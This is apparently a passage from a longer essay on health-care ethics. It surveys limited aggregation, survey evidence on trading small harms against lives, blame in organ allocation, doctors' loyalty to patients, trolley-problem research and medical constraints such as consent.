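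Voorhoeve (2018), in *Balancing small against large burdens*, imagines each person's situation in turn to explain why the gap between two claims should decide whether the smaller one counts. Morality allows people to care more about themselves than about strangers, within limits. A woman with a benign brain tumour that gives her constant, severe headaches could decently spend her money on her own cure rather than on saving a stranger's life, but a woman with a small, nearly painless cyst on her hand could not. So when the choice is between curing cysts and saving a life, everyone involved, including each person with a cyst, ought to agree that the life comes first. When the choice is between curing tumours and saving a life, people can reasonably disagree, and adding up the claims is a fair way to settle it.

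A utilitarian has a good reply to this argument. A person with a cyst should give up her cure if that alone would save a stranger's life. But if funding one life-saving operation means leaving a million cysts untreated, each person gives up her cure for a millionth of a life, and it is much less obvious that she should. Comparing people one at a time leaves out how many go untreated, and the two sides disagree about whether that number matters.

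### Oregon's list

In 1990 the US state of Oregon tried to set priorities for Medicaid, the public programme that pays for poor people's health care. A state commission listed treatments by their cost per QALY, and capping teeth ranked above treating appendicitis that would otherwise kill the patient. If the state had funded treatments in that order until the money ran out, it could have paid for tooth caps and let people die of appendicitis. After public outrage, Oregon withdrew the proposal and gave up ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness.

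Voorhoeve suggests that many people were objecting to the idea that enough capped teeth could outweigh a life. The usual diagnosis, according to Voorhoeve, is instead that the commission should have given more weight to a QALY when it went to someone facing a large burden. But even with the Norwegian committee's weights, tooth caps would still come first if surgery cost more than three times as much per QALY.

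The figures may also have been wrong. Suppose an operation for appendicitis costs $5,000 and gives a young adult another 50 good years, or $100 per QALY. A $50 tooth cap would have to be worth half a year of healthy life to be as cost-effective. Few utilitarians would believe that, so they could have shared the public's outrage and blamed the estimates rather than the rule. Oregon, the most famous failure of ranking by QALYs, is therefore weak evidence about which principle people hold.

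### What people say when researchers ask

The early surveys were small or oddly worded. Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 42 students how many people they would have to cure of another condition to equal the benefit of saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. About 40 per cent said that no number would be enough when the condition was a cyst, but only 5 per cent said so when it was a brain tumour. Laura Damschroder and colleagues asked 827 Americans to choose between curing ten people of quadriplegia and curing up to a million people of a lesser paralysis. Forty per cent would always cure the ten when the lesser condition was paralysis of one foot, compared with 7 per cent when it was paraplegia. Voorhoeve calculates from these answers that at least a fifth of the sample accepted aggregation only within limits. The true share is probably higher, because paralysis of one foot is not a trivial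 condition.

Luptakova and Voorhoeve designed a better test. They asked 389 people, broadly representative of the UK population, to advise the director of a health system who could fund only one of two programmes that cost the same. Each respondent answered two person trade-offs, starting with 100 patients in each group. One compared a rare disorder that kills within a few years with paraplegia, and the other compared the same disorder with a fungal infection of the toenails. Respondents could also answer that no number of the lesser cures was large enough.

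Of the whole sample, 33 per cent answered as limited aggregators, accepting that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh the 100 lives but denying this for the toenail condition. Another 12 per cent accepted it for both conditions, and 12 per cent accepted it for neither. The other 44 per cent did not always put the more severe condition first, even when the groups were the same size. Excluding that 44 per cent, about a fifth of respondents aggregated without limit and more than half aggregated within limits. The 12 per cent who aggregated without limit could include prioritarians as well as utilitarians, so the share of utilitarians may be smaller.

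The 44 per cent surprised the researchers, because utilitarians, prioritarians and limited aggregators all agree that 100 deaths matter more than 100 lesser harms. Most of these respondents wanted to give the two programmes equal priority. Only 6 per cent chose equal priority when the lesser harm affected toenails, but 39 per cent did when it was paraplegia. The paraplegia figure fell to 29 per cent after excluding people who had rated paraplegia and the fatal disorder as nearly equal in severity.

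Some may have been protesting the question. In Damschroder's earlier work, people gave more answers of this kind if the idea of rationing outraged them or if they were bad with numbers. Others may have been following a principle like that of the philosopher John Taurek, who argued that a bystander may take the side of anyone involved. On this view, because a person may save herself from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, a bystander may choose either group. Luptakova and Voorhoeve estimate that this view could account for roughly a quarter of the respondents whose answers the better-known principles don't explain.

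The wording of the severity question, which asked how difficult it is to live with each condition, suggests a third explanation. Someone can think that the fatal disorder is harder to live with and also that forty years of paraplegia add up to as much harm as dying of it. One respondent who would have cured the paraplegia first made nearly this argument, saying that the people with the fatal disease would not suffer indefinitely. A utilitarian who weighed the two conditions that way could have given the same answer, so the 44 per cent probably includes some people who were maximising.

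Kneer and Viehoff recruited 383 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of 324. In the first, 77 Americans advised a hospital manager who could build only one operating room. It could treat ten patients every three months for a serious condition, or a larger number for a milder one. Participants considered all six pairings of four conditions: appendicitis, a brain tumour, a damaged knee and a cyst. When the choice was between appendicitis and cysts, 94 per cent said that no number of cyst patients would outweigh the ten with appendicitis. Across the six pairs, 58 per cent said at least once, but not every time, that no number would be enough, which the researchers count as partial aggregation. Another 39 per cent said so every time, and 3 per cent never did.

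These shares depend a great deal on the method. For appendicitis against the brain tumour, 68 per cent of this sample said that no number would be enough, compared with only 5 per cent of Ubel's students. Ubel had asked which number would give an equal benefit, whereas Kneer and Viehoff asked what the manager should choose and offered "no matter how high" as a ready-made answer. People may well think that curing many tumours does more good than saving ten lives and still refuse to choose it. But the difference between the results is so large that nobody can say whether limited aggregators are a third of the public or well over half. The more reliable finding is that in all these studies, far more people refused to aggregate when the gap between the two harms was large than when it was small.

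### A threshold in Dutch health insurance

The Netherlands has written a limit of this kind into policy. Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe 2018 guidance from its National Health Care Institute, which advises the government on what compulsory health insurance should cover. Under this guidance, a condition that reduces a patient's health by less than 0.1 QALY a year has no claim on public money that could pay for life-saving treatment. Above that threshold, the institute accepts a higher cost per QALY for more severe conditions. Earlier versions of the plan made exceptions for minor treatments that save money in the long run or prevent something worse. The institute defended the rule as common sense but had no survey evidence that the public agreed. The British results provide some evidence of public support, if Dutch opinion is similar.

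The rule would exclude programme C and might also exclude B, depending on how long B's patients have left to live. They lose 2.5 QALYs to a disabling illness, which is 0.125 a year over 20 remaining years (above the threshold) but 0.05 a year over 50 (below it). Voorhoeve supports limited aggregation but thinks the threshold should be much lower in many cases.

Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, raises a more basic problem with applying the idea to a health budget. Philosophers usually imagine a choice between two groups, but a hospital has one sum of money and a long queue, and it can nearly always afford to help any two people in the queue. Suppose that one patient is dying and is cheap to save, a few have severe impairments that are very expensive to treat, and a great many have mild impairments that are cheap to treat. If the dying patient's claim sets the standard for which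 other claims count, the mild impairments don't count, so the hospital saves her and spends everything else on the few expensive cases. Without her in the queue, the hospital would have treated the mild cases, yet ignoring them does nothing for her, because she is saved either way.

Tomlin considers repeating the comparison after each decision, which solves this case but causes problems in others. Some medical decisions fit the simple picture, such as whether to fund research on one disease or another, but most decisions about which treatments to offer do not.

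### Adding claims in stages

Limited aggregation has problems even in a choice between two groups when the people within a group have different needs. Tomlin assumes that saving ten people from severe impairment outweighs saving one from death, that saving ten from mild impairment outweighs saving one from severe impairment, and that mild impairment is too minor to weigh against death.

Suppose a lifeboat crew can reach only one of two groups. Group A has 100 people facing mild impairment and Group B has ten facing severe impairment, so the crew heads for A. The crew then learns that A also includes someone who is dying, which should strengthen the case for going there. But if the strongest claim in either group sets the standard for which claims count, the 100 mild impairments no longer count, because they are too small beside a death. The ten severe impairments in B then outweigh the one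 death in A, so learning that someone in A is dying makes the crew turn around and go to B.

Tomlin also gives a counterexample to the repair that compares each claim only with claims in the other group. Suppose that group A has one dying person, group B has ten people facing severe impairment, and B wins narrowly. Now add one person facing mild impairment to A and a billion to B. The added claim in A counts because the strongest claim in B is a severe impairment, but the billion added to B do not count because A includes a dying person. The choice can therefore switch to A, even though B has gained a billion claims of the same size as the one added to A.

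Defenders of limited aggregation have answered with rules for pairing claims. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* proposes matching each claim with the relevant claim on the other side that is closest to it in strength. This would deal with both of Tomlin's cases. In the lifeboat case, the 100 mild impairments outweigh the ten severe ones, and the dying person is a further reason to go to A. In the other case, the mild impairment in A cancels one of the billion in B, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the death as before.

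Hart admits that no version of limited aggregation can avoid a different oddity, pointed out by the philosopher Joe Horton. Suppose that four lost limbs are as bad as one death, that four lost fingers are as bad as one case of paraplegia, and that lost fingers don't count against a death. One hospital can help either Ward A, where one man is dying, or Ward B, where five people will each lose a limb. Ward B takes priority. Another hospital can help either Ward C, where 100 people face paraplegia, or Ward D, where 1,000 people will each lose a finger. Ward D takes priority, because just 400 lost fingers are as bad as 100 cases of paraplegia.

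When A is merged with C, and B with D, the cases of paraplegia cancel the lost limbs. Nothing that remains can outweigh the death, since the fingers don't count against it. The merged ward of A and C wins, although A and C each lost on their own.

Hart compares this to football, where a team with the better player in every position can still lose, because some players work well together. The comparison is only partly convincing. Footballers affect each other's play, but moving a patient with a severed finger into another ward doesn't make the finger any less of a loss. Hart answers that the merger changes the reasons the hospital can give to the people it turns away, and that those reasons matter in their own right. A utilitarian would say that only the patients' losses matter, and that the merger doesn't change them.

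Matching rules can also conflict with what people think. Some of them, including one by the philosopher Victor Tadros, allow a trivial claim to break a tie once the larger claims have cancelled out. Kneer and Viehoff tested this in their second experiment, with 109 people. Two women have fatal snake bites, and a traveller has enough antidote for one. By going to the second woman, the traveller could also cure her husband's mild half-hour headache. Most respondents (55 per cent) said that the traveller should toss a coin. When the husband would otherwise have had mild headaches every week for the rest of his life, only 22 per cent said so, and 67 per cent would save the woman whose husband also needed help. Many people seem to think that a brief headache shouldn't deprive someone of an equal chance of survival.

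An older complaint is that ARC leads to circular choices. It can favour curing a thousand moderate ailments over saving one life, and curing a million minor ailments over curing the thousand moderate ones, but saving the life over curing the million minor ones. Voorhoeve replies that curing the million when someone's life is at stake is a different option from curing them when it is not, because only the first disrespects the dying person. Privitera (2017) argues that this defence fails. In practice the circularity does little harm if a health service considers all three options together, since the minor ailments then no longer count and ARC favours curing the moderate ones, but it is a serious problem for anyone who compares options two at a time.

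Under a fixed threshold, whether a claim counts does not depend on who else needs help. *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim, 2024) defends a version in which no number of lesser harms can outweigh a harm that seriously impairs a person's life. The drawback is that the smallest improvement for someone on the serious side of the threshold takes priority over any improvement for any number of people on the other side.

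### Small risks of death

Health services rarely have to choose between preventing a certain death and preventing a certain migraine. Suppose instead that a service can give each of ten million people either a pill that prevents one migraine or a vaccine that lowers their risk of death by one in ten million. Each person might sensibly prefer the pill, since people routinely accept risks that small for convenience. But if everyone gets the pill, the service should expect about one death that the vaccine would have prevented. The service should therefore hand out the pills if it considers each person's prospects, but judged by what will actually happen, it would be letting someone die to prevent ten million migraines, which limited aggregation forbids.

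A utilitarian has no such problem, because the expected total is the same from either point of view. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses cases involving risk to argue that no adequate version of limited aggregation is possible. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same argument works without risk, and that the real conflict is with certain principles about sequences of choices, which Wu thinks are false. Ten years after ARC appeared, Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, was still asking how the view should apply to risk at all. That is a large gap for a principle meant for health services, because screening and vaccination mostly give small reductions in risk to a great many people.

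### Where to draw the line

Critics also complain that limited aggregation is too vague to use. A health service would need to know which harms count against which others, and how many smaller harms outweigh one larger harm. QALYs can be used to calculate that number, but not to decide which harms count against each other.

Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, uses the permission to favour oneself to test whether a claim counts. It does if one could sympathise with its holder for wanting to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. But people disagree widely about how much they may favour themselves. In Kneer and Viehoff's third experiment, 138 people considered a hospital near a sawmill that could save either many severed fingers or one patient with a head injury. About two-thirds said that no number of fingers could outweigh the life.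 The participants then said how much they would be morally required to sacrifice to rescue a stranger from a burning building.

If Voorhoeve's test describes how people think, those who refused to count fingers against a life should believe they must give up a finger to save one. Yet 41 per cent of them said their duty stopped at something less than a finger, such as a bruised ankle. Another 24 per cent said they would have to accept anything short of death. Among those willing to count fingers, 60 per cent said their duty stopped at less than a finger. The difference is in the direction Voorhoeve would expect, but the overall correlation was very weak. Kneer and Viehoff rightly add that this can't refute Voorhoeve, who is describing what morality permits rather than what people think it permits. But it does mean a health service couldn't find the line just by asking the public.

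A sharp cutoff also means that a small measurement error can cause a large loss. Under the one-tenth rule, if B could reach 1,000 patients who each gain 2 QALYs, their claims just count, and B's 2,000 QALYs outweigh A's 200. If each gains 1.9, their claims don't count, and the authority gives up 1,900 QALYs to gain 200. A small error changes a maximiser's choice only when the two totals are nearly equal, so little is lost. A defender could soften the jump by letting claims lose weight gradually as the gap widens. Or she could reply that many useful distinctions have borderline cases, and that paraplegia against a brief migraine is far from being one.

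### Whether anyone can imagine a billion migraines

Utilitarians have also tried to explain away the intuition that no number of migraines could outweigh a death. People are bad at imagining large numbers, and their concern often fails to grow in proportion to the number of people affected, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. The thought of a billion migraines may feel about as bad as the thought of a million. If so, the intuition comes more from the limits of human imagination than from morality. Derek Parfit and John Broome have given reasons to distrust intuitions about very large numbers.

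Voorhoeve takes seriously the explanation that people are insensitive to large numbers, but finds gaps in the evidence for it. Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll, who study how people react to genocide, suggest that saving 88 people may not feel much different from saving 87. Research on the sense of number also supports the explanation. Young children, and adults in Amazonian tribes without formal schooling, place 3 about halfway between 0 and 10 on a line, as if each further unit were smaller than the last. But schoolchildren place 3 correctly by about the age of ten, and the people surveyed about trade-offs between small benefits and a life were educated adults. The untrained sense of number also seems to be roughly logarithmic, and a logarithm grows without limit, so enough migraines should feel worse than a death.

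People who say that no number of migraines could outweigh one death may still be adding up the migraines, but on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase feels like one equal step. Going from one migraine to ten billion, more than one for everybody alive, takes only ten steps. If a death feels worse than those ten steps combined, no number of migraines that could ever occur will feel like enough, and "no number" is a natural way to say so.

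Difficulty grasping huge numbers can't fully explain why people refuse to aggregate. In Kneer and Viehoff's first experiment, 56 per cent said that no number of patients with a damaged knee could outweigh ten with the brain tumour. Both conditions are painful and neither is fatal, so anyone willing to add up the harms might have needed only a few dozen knee patients to outweigh the ten, and that number is easy to imagine. People who refused to aggregate also didn't differ noticeably from the rest in education or in how much they enjoyed careful thinking, although a sample of 77 could easily miss a modest difference.

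Voorhoeve proposes a way to tell the two explanations apart. If people feel large numbers too weakly, each option still has a fixed, if distorted, value for them, and their choices between pairs of options should fit a single ranking. If they follow something like ARC, some of them should choose in the circle described earlier, putting the thousand moderate ailments ahead of the life, the million minor ones ahead of the moderate ones, and the life ahead of the million minor ones. The surveys by Luptakova and Voorhoeve and by Kneer and Viehoff did not test for this pattern, so it remains unclear how far the refusal to trade a life for migraines comes from moral conviction and how far from a failure to grasp large numbers.

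## Blame, loyalty and harm done as a means

In the surveys about migraines and toenails, the patients were strangers with no history, and helping one group never meant injuring the other. Real patients have histories, and many have a doctor who is supposed to be on their side. A pure utilitarian maximiser cares about these things only if they affect future outcomes. It would also injure one person to help others whenever that raised total wellbeing. Most people don't think this way, but the evidence is patchier than the popularity of the examples suggests.

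### Patients who helped cause their illness

In the early 2020s about 98,000 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney transplant, and only about 20,000 kidneys became available each year. Lok Chan and colleagues (2024) used vignettes to ask members of the public to choose between two such patients. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) later gave the same vignettes to language models in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, and most of the models chose at random.

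In the main experiment, 445 participants chose whether to give a kidney to patient A, give it to patient B or leave the decision to chance. B had often engaged in an unhealthy behaviour (heavy drinking, drug abuse or smoking) that A had never engaged in. B stopped after the diagnosis, and B's doctor thought a relapse unlikely and expected B to recover as well and live as long as A. Participants gave the kidney to A in nearly 68 per cent of choices and to B in about 3 per cent, and left it to chance in the rest.

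If participants accepted the doctor's forecast, the two options had the same total benefit, and a maximiser would have had no reason to prefer either patient. The result therefore shows that most people use a patient's past to break ties, but not how much health they would give up to favour the blameless patient, because nobody asked them to choose between A and B when B would live longer.

Chan and colleagues also varied what the patients knew. One group read that B had known the behaviour could damage the kidneys, and 71 per cent of their choices went to A. The figure was 70 per cent in a second group, who read that B hadn't known but could easily have found out, and 62 per cent in a third, who read that B hadn't known and had no easy way to find out. Blame for taking a known risk can't explain that last figure. Some participants may have disapproved of the behaviour itself, and others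 may not have believed the doctor's forecast.

Participants' views about fault followed a different pattern. They thought B was more at fault for missing out on the kidney if B had known the risk than if B hadn't. If B hadn't known, it made little difference whether B could have found out. On average, participants were close to neutral about whether it would be unfair to base the decision on B's behaviour at all.

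An earlier experiment with 188 people suggests that people judge a patient less harshly if the patient changes their behaviour. When a heavy drinker kept drinking after the diagnosis, 75 per cent held the patient responsible for not getting a kidney, compared with 52 per cent when the patient stopped. The experiment didn't control for the two patients' prospects, so some people may have considered whether the new kidney would last.

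Future benefit sometimes matters more to people than past blame. *Prospective Intention-Based Lifestyle Contracts* reports a survey in which 41 per cent of respondents agreed that priority should depend on whether patients were responsible for their disease. Respondents then chose between two patients who needed expensive surgery for blood clots. One had contributed to her illness but was willing to change her lifestyle to make the most of the treatment. The other was blameless but unwilling to change his lifestyle. About 51 per cent chose the first patient, as a maximiser would have, while 17 per cent chose the second and 32 per cent tossed a coin.

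Survey results on whether health behaviour should affect care vary widely. Winkelhage and Diederich (2012), in *The Relevance of Personal Characteristics in Allocating Health Care Resources*, cite one national survey in which only 3 per cent of people considered health behaviour important in allocating care, and another, from Germany, in which 68 per cent wanted smokers to pay more for medical services and 76 per cent wanted drug users to. Charging a smoker more is a much milder penalty than giving a kidney to someone else instead, so the two surveys may conflict less than they seem to. When Winkelhage and Diederich asked 120 people in Bremen to rank made-up patients who differed in six ways, lifestyle mattered less than age, severity or the size of the benefit.

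Doctors are ambivalent too. *An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility* suggests that doctors find responsibility more relevant when a case is detailed and treating one patient means turning another away. In the interviews for *‘There is no such thing as getting sick justly or unjustly’*, some clinicians thought that under severe scarcity it could be fair to other patients to give lower priority to someone with harmful habits. More often, they justified considering a patient's behaviour by its effect on the prognosis, a reason a utilitarian can share.

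The philosophical case for counting blame in its own right rests on fairness rather than consequences. *Justice and liability in organ allocation* compares the allocation of livers to self-defence. If someone's conduct means that either they or another person must be harmed, it seems fairer for the person responsible to bear the harm. On this argument, alcoholics who are responsible for needing a liver should generally have lower priority, although the essay accepts that it may be unfair to single them out when other patients have also damaged their health.

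The usual objection is that doctors can't tell who is responsible. *Should responsibility be used as a tiebreaker* notes that poverty and early role models strongly influence drinking, and that few people make an informed decision to risk addiction. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* adds that it can be hard to establish that drinking caused the disease. These are good reasons for a hospital not to act on blame, but they don't show that people are wrong to care about it. They also don't apply to Chan's vignettes, where the reader knows far more about the patient than a doctor usually would.

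### One patient or many

In 1990 the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that doctors make different decisions for one patient than for a group of patients with the same symptoms. According to Michael Lewis's account in Nautilus, doctors thinking about an individual were more likely to order extra tests and less likely to ask whether the patient wanted to donate organs after death.

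A maximiser's advice shouldn't change in this way. Suppose testing one such patient changes total well-being by v, after subtracting any loss to everyone else. Testing n of them changes it by nv, which has the same sign as v, so the number of patients doesn't affect whether testing raises or lowers total well-being.

Redelmeier and Tversky found it odd to endorse a treatment in every single case and reject it in general. Doctors may put the patient first when they picture one person and society first when they picture a policy, but Redelmeier and Tversky thought this explanation was incomplete because the same doctor held both views. Many doctors wrote to the *New England Journal of Medicine* to object.

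Later researchers had trouble replicating the effect. In *Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups*, Dekay, Nickerson and colleagues (2000) gave 1,013 prospective jurors one of the scenarios that Redelmeier and Tversky had given to students, about a risky treatment for a blood condition. When they took account of how strongly people recommended the treatment, they found no significant difference between the individual and the group. When they improved the wording of the answers and counted only yes or no, people were more willing to recommend the treatment to the group, the opposite of the original result. In another experiment, doctors, medical students and undergraduates ranked nine flu vaccines and the option of no vaccine, and their rankings did not differ significantly whether they had one patient in mind or 1,000.

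Dekay and colleagues concluded that the reported differences are not robust. That seems right for risky treatments, but it is less clear for the extra tests and the question about organ donation. The risks and benefits of the blood treatment all fall on the patients who take it, so a doctor's loyalty to one patient doesn't conflict with anyone else's interests. An extra test uses money that could help other people, and a donated organ goes to a stranger. Loyalty should matter most in these two cases, which the jurors didn't consider.

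Thinking about individuals can even bring people closer to maximisation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Medical Resources Allocated Equally Across Groups, but More Efficiently Across Individuals* describes research in which people allocated transplant organs among candidates. When the candidates were presented as groups, people tended to share the organs equally and ignore the chances of success. They paid more attention to those chances when the candidates were presented as individuals.

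People who give the same answer for one patient and for a thousand aren't necessarily adding up outcomes. Many people refuse a single bet with an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100 but accept a hundred such bets, because their total winnings will probably exceed their total losses. Patients can't pool their results this way. If a treatment gives five patients ten more years each and takes two years each from five others, the total is a gain of 40 years, but the five who lost two years get nothing back. People who see it that way may decide what is best for one patient and apply that decision to everyone.

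### What a doctor owes the patient

In Nautilus, Redelmeier says that doctors both act for each patient and protect society, and that these roles can conflict. Professional codes tend to favour the patient. In the World Medical Association's Declaration of Geneva, the modern successor to the Hippocratic oath, doctors pledge to make their patient's health and well-being their first consideration.

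A doctor's duty to a patient goes beyond kindness. The doctor should recommend what is best for that patient, keep her secrets, and not abandon her because someone else would benefit slightly more. Philosophers call such a duty agent-relative because it gives different people different aims, in this case for each doctor to look after their own patients. Under utilitarian maximisation, all doctors would share the aim of maximising total welfare, and any of them should neglect a patient whenever doing so raised that total.

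The main argument for the duty is that patients are unusually vulnerable. They undress, admit to things they have told nobody else, and let a stranger make them unconscious. They usually can't check the advice they get. A patient who suspected that her doctor was weighing her interests against those of everyone else in the hospital would have good reason to hold something back.

A doctor's duty of loyalty to each patient has limits. A course of antibiotics might be the safest choice for one patient, but overprescribing helps resistant bacteria to spread, and the doctor has to give that some weight. Loyalty also can't settle which of a doctor's own two patients should get the only bed. Health systems deal with part of the problem by giving the conflicting jobs to different people. NICE decides which drugs are worth their price, and a GP then does the best she can for each patient with what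 the NHS offers. In the United States, a national network sets the rules for allocating kidneys, so a surgeon can't move a favourite patient to the top of the list.

A utilitarian can approve of all this, since patients who trust their doctors probably end up healthier. But if a doctor were certain that quietly neglecting one patient would produce more well-being overall, utilitarian maximisation would require her to do it, even though most doctors understand their duty to the patient as forbidding it.

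### Five organs and one healthy patient

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson described a more extreme conflict. A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs, and a healthy person with the right blood type comes in for a check-up. The surgeon could save all five by killing this person and transplanting the organs. If the six lives are equally good and nobody ever finds out, killing the visitor leaves four more people alive. Most people think the surgeon must not do it, and a utilitarian who agrees has to say the story leaves something out, such as the long-term harm a hospital like that would do.

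Most people don't believe that killing one person to save five is always wrong. The trolley problem, which *Early ethics* traces to Philippa Foot in 1967 and to Thomson's later variations, shows why. In the switch version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the bystander can again save five at the expense of one, but only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

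In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 website visitors about the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem and a third version, the loop, in which the trolley can go onto a side track where one worker's body will stop it before it reaches the five. Averaged across countries, 81 per cent would sacrifice one person in the switch version, 72 per cent in the loop and 51 per cent on the footbridge. The order was the same in every country.

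A maximiser would sacrifice the one person in all three cases. Everybody in the sample answered all three questions, so in an average country at most about half can have chosen the sacrifice every time, and at least 30 per cent must have diverted the trolley at the switch but refused to push the man.

A traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a death as a side effect of doing good can be permissible when causing the same death as a means is not. The worker at the switch dies as a side effect, since the bystander would prefer the side track to be empty. The man on the bridge is the means of stopping the trolley. But the worker in the loop is arguably a means too, and acceptance there is only nine points lower than at the switch. It falls another 21 points on the footbridge, where the bystander has to push someone. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes experiments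 that separated intention from physical force, in which people found harm least acceptable when it involved both.

The doctrine may still be right as a moral principle, since it seems hard to defend a difference between pushing a man and dropping him through a trapdoor. But as a description of how people judge, it leaves out much of what influences their answers.

The sample was huge but far from representative. Visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third were young men with a college education, so the percentages are less reliable than the order. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* mentions a similar study in 45 countries with broadly consistent results. It also notes that people in Eastern countries accepted sacrifice less often than Westerners, although differences within Asia were large. *Small-scale utilitarianism* found high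 acceptance in a farming population in Nicaragua, so wealth and urban living don't fully explain the pattern.

Awad and colleagues suggest that some of the variation comes from how risky it is to give an unpopular answer. Other research has found that people trust someone less after learning that he would sacrifice one person to save five. In societies where it is hard to replace old friends with new ones, acceptance of the sacrifice was lower in all three versions, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67. Some people may therefore have chosen the answer that would make them look trustworthy.

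### Why a "utilitarian" answer doesn't make a utilitarian

Psychologists often call the decision to sacrifice one person to save five "utilitarian". But it shows only that someone preferred five lives to one in a particular case, which most moral theories allow in the switch version of the trolley problem. Refusing is ambiguous too. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* suggests that Japanese participants who didn't pull the lever may have been avoiding responsibility for other people's lives rather than following a rule against killing.

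Answers to the standard dilemmas also don't distinguish between several motives. Sacrificing one person always requires acting and always saves more people, so someone who wants to save the most people gives the same answer as someone who has no strong objection to killing and prefers to act. *Beyond Trolleyology* discusses the CNI model, which separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for inaction. To separate them, researchers add dilemmas in which the harm outweighs the benefit and others in which a norm requires someone to act.

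Guy Kahane and colleagues drew a different distinction in 2018 with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, on which people rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7. Four statements measure what they call instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt innocent people for the greater good. One of these says that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it is necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. The other five measure impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone's well-being. One says people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it, since they can be healthy with one. Another says it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need when it could do others a great deal of good.

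A consistent utilitarian should score high on both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, but in the general public the two are only weakly related. People with more empathy tended to score higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. People with more psychopathic traits tended to score higher on instrumental harm. So a person who would push the man off the bridge may want to save the five people, or may just be less troubled than others by killing someone.

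Trolley problems leave out impartial beneficence, the half of utilitarianism that requires far more of ordinary people. Hardly anyone will ever face a runaway trolley, but most adults have a spare kidney, and the waiting list for transplants is long. Very few give a kidney to a stranger. This is some evidence about how people choose, though it doesn't prove that they reject the principle, because people often fail to do what they think is right.

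### Trolleys and real behaviour

Another objection is that what people say about trolleys predicts little about what they do. Dries Bostyn and colleagues tested this in 2018. Participants believed that a machine was about to give a painful electric shock to five mice, and that they could press a button to send it to a single mouse in another cage instead. (No mouse received a shock.) In a hypothetical version, 66 per cent of people said they would press the button. Faced with real mice, 84 per cent pressed it. Their answers to a set of trolley-style dilemmas didn't predict who would press the button.

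Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene replied that trolley problems are tools for studying how people think, much as visual illusions are tools for studying sight, and nobody expects an illusion to predict how well a person drives. This is a fair defence of the dilemmas as psychology, but not of using the 51 per cent figure to forecast what doctors or patients would accept. The mouse experiment doesn't settle what they would accept either, since shocking a mouse is very different from killing a person, but it suggests that hypothetical answers can make people look less willing to cause harm for a larger benefit than they are.

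For medicine, the rules that doctors actually work under are better evidence than either.

### Medical rules that act as constraints

A constraint is a limit on what may be done to someone, even when crossing it would raise total welfare. The most familiar example is the requirement of consent. A competent adult can refuse an operation that would save her life, and in English and American law a doctor who operates anyway can be liable for battery, even if the operation succeeds.

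The same protection applies when other people's lives are at stake. In 1978 Robert McFall, who was dying of a bone marrow disease in Pennsylvania, asked a court to order his cousin David Shimp to donate marrow. Shimp was a suitable donor and faced little risk, but had refused. The judge called the refusal morally indefensible but declined to order the procedure, although a maximiser who considered only the two cousins would have ordered it. McFall died soon afterwards.

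Organ donation has stricter rules. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine requires a living donor's specific consent and bars taking organs from people who are unable to give it. A living donor can consent to giving a kidney but not a heart, because the dead donor rule forbids surgeons from causing a person's death by removing vital organs. World Health Organization guidance also says that the doctors who declare a donor dead should not take part in the transplant, which protects the dying patient from a doctor with divided loyalties. Similarly, the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research on people, doesn't allow the search for knowledge to take precedence over participants' rights.

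A maximiser that gave a very large weight to harm done without consent would follow these rules in some cases but not in others. If killing a patient counted as badly as ten other deaths, the surgeon would leave the visitor alone, because one body can't save that many people. But suppose researchers could develop a vaccine a year sooner by infecting a hundred unwilling people, and the vaccine would save a million lives. A maximiser using a weight of ten, or even a thousand, would infect them, which the Declaration of Helsinki forbids.

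A constraint against killing patients for their organs forbids a surgeon to kill one patient even if that is the only way to stop two other surgeons from each killing one. The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed this puzzle in 1974. If such killings are so terrible, one would expect a good surgeon to want as few of them as possible. Utilitarians see the puzzle as a sign that constraints are irrational. Defenders answer that a constraint governs how each person treats others and doesn't set a target for the world to reach. On their view, no one may use the patient, even in a good cause. That describes the constraint accurately, but a utilitarian can reasonably say that it doesn't explain why the other two patients should die for it.

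Medical constraints are not absolute in practice either. Many countries allow doctors to isolate a patient with infectious tuberculosis against his will to protect other people. Doctors also vary in how seriously they take a refusal. *Confronting Patients' Refusal to Undergo Treatment* reports a survey of 393 hospital physicians in Lithuania. In two cases involving acute or urgent conditions, 64 per cent and 73 per cent said they would treat the patient despite the refusal. Many of these doctors evidently put a good outcome ahead of consent. But they would be overriding the patient for her own good, and a doctor willing to do that might still refuse to harm her to save five others.

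## Whether any single utility function fits human values

Most of the people described so far weren't adding up welfare, but they could have been maximising something else. Someone who puts severely ill patients first, favours parents and would never kill one patient to save five may have consistent priorities that no simple total captures. Decision theorists have a precise test for this, which checks whether a person's preferences are consistent with each other and doesn't require knowing what she values.

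### Four axioms and what they prove

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the test in terms of lotteries. A lottery is any option whose outcomes have known probabilities, such as an operation with a 90 per cent chance of a cure and a 10 per cent chance of death. Their theorem has four axioms, which Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, applies to ethical preferences as well as economic ones:

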